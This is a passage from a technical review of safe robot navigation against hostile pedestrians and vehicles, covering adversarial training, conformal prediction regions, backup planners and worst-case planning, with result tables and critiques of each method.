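The researchers keep the front car's speed between 12 and 30 metres per second and its braking at or below 6 metres per second squared, so that every collision is preventable. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres apart, and the front car brakes as hard as allowed to its minimum speed. On a slippery road where the follower can brake at only 3.9 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks to about 46 metres if the follower brakes at once and 28 metres if it reacts a second late. A follower that keeps a normal distance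 can therefore avoid the crash, so a collision counts as its mistake.

The follower starts as a network that imitates the simulator's standard driver. Further training makes it reduce the adversary's success, but with a penalty of

w · |a − a_original|

where a is its action, a_original is what the untuned network would have done, and w is a fixed weight. This discourages the follower from forgetting how to drive in normal traffic. It also trains against several adversaries at once, each of which keeps learning.

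Kuutti and colleagues then trained five new adversaries against each finished follower, for 2,500 episodes each. The last column gives the average number of collisions per adversary.

| Follower trained against | Average gap in normal traffic | Collisions in normal traffic | Collisions with new adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 2.0 s | 0 | 800 |
| One fixed adversary, without the penalty | 21.1 s | 0 | 0 |
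| One fixed adversary | 3.3 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| One learning adversary | 2.0 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 5 learning adversaries | 2.0 s | 0 | 456 |
| 25 learning adversaries | 2.0 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50 learning adversaries | 2.0 s | 0 | 320 |

With 25 adversaries, collisions fell by 90% and the car drove in normal traffic much as it had before. Training against a single adversary was worse than no adversarial training, unless the follower avoided collisions by staying an average of 585 metres behind. The same over-conservatism made CARRL's robot run away from pedestrians. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that 50 adversaries did worse than 25 because total training was fixed, which left less practice against each one.

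This is a strong test because the adversaries are new. When Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against one adversary, a newly trained adversary beat it as often as the old one had. ARC's follower resisted new adversaries much better, although the counts include early episodes in which those adversaries were still learning. The task is also much easier than crossing a plaza, because the follower can always brake and the adversary is always in front and never turns round to chase it.

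### Starting with a clumsy opponent

Holgado-Alvarez and colleagues' obstacle, which moves only sideways, comes from a training method called Hi-QARL. The robot is a simulated four-legged Unitree GO1. One network decides where it should go and another moves its legs. The obstacle learns to get as close to the robot as it can.

Hi-QARL uses temperature to set how rational the obstacle is, as Reddi and colleagues do. The objective is

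max over π of min over μ of J(π, μ) + β · H(π) − τ · H(μ)

where H is *entropy*, a measure of how random a policy's choices are, β sets how much the robot gains from varying its actions, and τ is the obstacle's temperature. Because the obstacle minimises the whole expression, the last term rewards it for acting at random, and more so at a higher τ.

An obstacle that always moved at random would be easy to train against, but Reddi and colleagues note that the resulting policy is less robust. Hi-QARL therefore lowers the temperature in stages. It draws τ from a probability distribution p and regularly updates p by solving

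minimise KL(p ‖ target), subject to average J ≥ ξ and KL(p ‖ p_old) ≤ κ

KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how much two distributions differ. The target distribution is concentrated near zero, so each update makes the obstacle more rational. The first condition keeps the obstacle from becoming more rational until the robot's average reward reaches a threshold ξ, and the second limits the size of each update.

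The researchers tested the robot in a room with a well-trained hostile obstacle and two static obstacles in random places. Averaged over 10 random seeds, Hi-QARL scored 0.39 for robustness. The older adversarial method, without the entropy terms, scored 0.13. Robots that had trained with a static obstacle or a randomly moving one scored 0.

The table shows these scores with percent signs, which may be a mistake. A score of 0.39% would mean that even the best robot succeeded about once in 256 attempts. If the scores are fractions, it succeeded in 39% of tests.

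The score of zero after training with random movement contrasts with Lim and Soh's box task, where a human who wandered more widely was enough to prepare the robot. But this obstacle could block the robot, unlike the human in their task. The room may also have been too hard for the robots that scored zero, so the result is weak evidence of how much random practice helps in general. Even the successful robot can handle only one moving obstacle at a time, and it has never encountered one that follows it.

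### Giving unusual people more room

The robot that Pohland and colleagues built, described earlier, estimates how unpredictable each person is, and its reward makes it keep farther from those with high scores. They created unpredictable people for its training by blending two movements:

pedestrian's move = (1 − ρ) · ORCA move + ρ · random move

The number ρ, called the *deviation*, differs from pedestrian to pedestrian. Training began with ordinary ORCA pedestrians, and the maximum deviation then rose by 0.1 every 2,000 episodes, up to 0.5.

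In the test with three kinds of pedestrian, the original robot had 153 collisions in 100 scenarios and the final version had 28, a drop of 82%. The final version also spent 10.8% of its time in people's personal space, down from 17.0%. But giving the robot the estimate without changing its reward raised total collisions from 39 to 84, perhaps because the robot had learned patterns specific to the random walkers in its training.

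The distance covered by the penalty may be too small for a pursuer. Even when ρ is at its maximum of 1, the reward penalises the robot only for coming within 1.2 metres. In the earlier pursuit example, where both parties moved at 1 metre per second and the robot had a turning radius of 1 metre, the collision zone reached 2.44 metres beyond the point of contact, so a robot that let the pursuer come within 1.2 metres directly ahead could no longer escape. The random part of the training movement also has no target, so the robot never learned to expect odd movements that keep bringing a person closer.

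### Widening the region after a wrong forecast

Other methods forecast where each pedestrian will be and estimate how wrong the forecast might be. *Conformal prediction* draws a region around the forecast that should contain the true position a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The standard version sets the size of the region from past errors and assumes that future errors will be similar. An adaptive version corrects the size after every observation:

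q_new = q_old + η · (m − α)

Here q is the radius of the region, η is a step size, α is the permitted share of misses, and m is 1 if the pedestrian ended up outside the region and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.1 and η at 0.1 metres, a miss adds 9 centimetres to the radius and a correct forecast subtracts 1 centimetre. The radius settles where about one forecast in ten misses.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, run three such updates with different step sizes for each forecast, and favour whichever has worked best recently. The robot receives the forecasts and the radii as inputs. During training it also receives a penalty for entering the regions, and the training method adjusts the weight of this penalty to keep its average total per run close to a set limit.

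In the first test, each robot moved among 20 people who avoided one another but ignored the robot. The robots had trained in similar crowds. In the second test, 20% of the people could move at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. SafeCrowdNav and CrowdNav++ are earlier learned methods.

| Robot | Success, usual crowd | Success, with fast people | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
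| Full method, learned forecasts | 96.9% | 87.2% | 9.8 |
| Full method, constant-velocity forecasts | 96.0% | 87.1% | 9.0 |
| Radii as inputs only, no cost limit | 94.1% | 77.0% | 17.1 |
| No radii and no cost limit | 92.7% | 74.2% | 18.5 |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.1% | 73.2% | 12.9 |
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1% | 69.7% | 19.4 |

Success fell by 9 to 10 points with the full method and by 13 to 19 without it. As in Pohland and colleagues' experiment, uncertainty information helped little until training also penalised the robot for ignoring it.

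The more cautious robot took longer. Among the fast people, successful runs averaged 18.3 seconds with the full method and learned forecasts, compared with 13.3 seconds for the robot with no radii or cost limit. A designer can trade some safety for speed by raising the cost limit. In the usual crowd, tripling it cut the average time from 18.5 to 13.0 seconds but raised the collision rate from 2.8% to 6.2%.

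Yao and colleagues also varied how the people in training treated the robot. A robot trained with the full method among people who avoided it collided with people who ignored it in 49.5% of tests. One trained among people who ignored it collided with such people in 2.9% of tests, and had almost no collisions with people who avoided it. The conformal regions therefore did not make up for training among people who avoided the robot.

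A plausible reason is that the regions measure how wrong the forecasts are, and people who ignore the robot can be easy to forecast, as can some pursuers. Suppose a pedestrian turns sharply towards the robot and then walks in a straight line. A constant-velocity forecast made just before the turn is wrong, which adds 9 centimetres to the radius for the next step. The following forecasts are accurate, so the radius shrinks as the pedestrian approaches. The robot still has a correct forecast that the pedestrian is heading for its path. But if it swerves and the pedestrian turns again, the next forecast is wrong too, and the region may grow too slowly to help.

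### Ellipses and backup plans

A circular region wastes space when most errors lie in one direction. If forecasts are wrong by up to 0.6 metres along a person's path but only 0.1 metres to either side, a circle must cover 1.13 square metres, while an ellipse needs 0.19. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) learns the shape of the ellipse from each person's past errors and uses the adaptive update to set its size. It also adjusts the safety penalty according to the worst 5% of recent training runs instead of the average run.

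They compared their robot with Yao and colleagues' method in three unfamiliar crowds. The success rate rose from 70.6% to 77.7% when a stream of people crossed the robot's route, from 77.4% to 84.8% when two streams merged, and from 69.8% to 75.4% when most people sped up partway through. The ellipses accounted for most of the gain in the crossing stream but only about one point when people sped up, and the rest came from the new training.

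Even the better regions missed too many positions when conditions changed. Forty steps into the crossing test, circles meant to contain 90% of the one-step positions contained 52%, and ellipses contained 74%. Coverage recovered later. A pursuer needs only one period when the regions are often wrong, and a long-run average of 90% can hide such a period.

An adaptive region can also grow so large that the robot can't find a way through. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by using a planner that avoids the regions where possible but always produces a route. A separate check then requires the route to stay outside every region by a safe margin. If the route fails, the robot checks a list of alternatives such as slowing down, waiting or turning while braking. If none passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

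They also add a term to the conformal update that depends on the total excess of misses so far, which corrects a long run of errors more firmly. They prove that

share of steps too close to someone ≤ δ + (a term that shrinks over time) + (share of steps with an untracked person) + (share of steps with no certified action)

where δ is the permitted share of misses. The bound holds however the pedestrians behave, so it would cover a pursuer too. But a pursuer can create many moments in which no action passes the check, and each of them loosens the bound. It also limits the share of time the robot spends too close to people, whereas a single collision may last only a moment.

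In simulated crowds of eight people walking towards the robot, CoCoNav reached its goal in 90% of runs and took 39 seconds on average. An older planner that also used adaptive conformal regions took 102 seconds and never reached its goal within the time limit. Each setting had only 10 runs, so the collision rates are imprecise. A robot that collided a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of completing ten runs without a collision. Many of CoCoNav's backup plans involve slowing down or stopping, which doesn't prevent contact with a pedestrian who is trying to collide with the robot.

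### Planning for the worst only when it matters

Planning for the worst throughout an encounter makes a robot slow. Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, reserve it for the moment when a collision could happen. Their robot searches through possible sequences of moves about four seconds ahead. For most of each sequence it assumes that pedestrians will behave as expected, and only in the final period, T, does it assume the worst. It chooses the sequence that maximises

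average of (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}) + min over o of Q(s_T, a_T, o)

where r is the reward in each period and o is the pedestrian's move in the last one. A fully worst-case planner would take the minimum over the pedestrian's moves in every period. In practice, the robot discards any sequence in which a pedestrian could cause a collision with a limited change of velocity.

In 20 simulated trials with three pedestrians, the robot with the selective planner took an average of 3.22 seconds longer than if it had driven straight to its goal. With a fully worst-case planner the delay was 4.95 seconds, so the selective planner cut it by 35%. Neither planner had a collision, but one with no safety check would have collided in 70% of the trials.

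A simpler planner did almost as well. It planned on the assumption that everyone would cooperate and slowed down whenever a collision became possible, which added 3.35 seconds. The 0.13-second difference between it and the selective planner could easily be due to chance. The selective planner was more clearly better in smoothness, with unplanned slowdowns in 15% of trials, compared with 70% for the simpler one.

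The pedestrians included "aggressive" ones who insisted on passing in front of the robot, but none who wanted to hit it. Lo and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't consider adversarial agents. Their method assumes that an encounter ends once the robot and the pedestrian have passed each other, but a pursuer can turn back. They also don't count contact as a collision when the robot is moving at 0.3 metres per second or less, because they reason that people easily avoid slow objects. A pursuer could therefore walk into the slowed robot without the contact being counted. The pedestrians walked at 1 metre per second and the robot moved at 0.8, so a determined pedestrian could always have caught it in the open.

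The event-triggered rule for passing a lamppost, described earlier, applies a similar idea to a pedestrian who may be hostile, but it calculates the last safe moment from a full pursuit game.

### Unusual is not the same as hostile

Most current tests of crowd navigation use people who are indifferent to the robot. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), for example, 20 simulated people avoid one another but don't react to the robot. This is a sensible precaution, because it prevents the robot from succeeding by forcing people to give way. But unlike a fast, indifferent walker, who soon moves on, a pursuer responds to each of the robot's attempts to escape.

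Tests with several robots have a similar gap. *GIANT* (le Fevre Sejersen, Suzumura and Kayacan, 2026) tests robots that share narrow corridors and doorways, with errors of up to 0.1 metres added to the positions they observe. This is about the ε_rob at which CARRL earned the most reward. The robots coped well, but all of them were trying to avoid one another. The researchers list robustness to adversarial agents as future work and say that it will need its own training and tests.

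No published study appears to compare any of these defences with an observation defence such as CARRL against the same pursuers. Their separate results can't be compared directly because the tests differed. ARC reduced collisions by 90% in tests where the car could brake and the adversary was always in front of it. In CARRL's tests, the robot couldn't brake, and the pursuer could approach from any side but followed a script.

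A designer might be able to combine adversarial training with CARRL, because the first changes the values a robot learns and the second changes how it picks an action from them. A deep Q-network trained with pursuers could still use CARRL's rule to allow for sensor errors, and CARRL's certificate would then be based on values that reflect some hostile behaviour. However, the combined caution might keep the robot from ever reaching the doorway. Nobody appears to have tried this.
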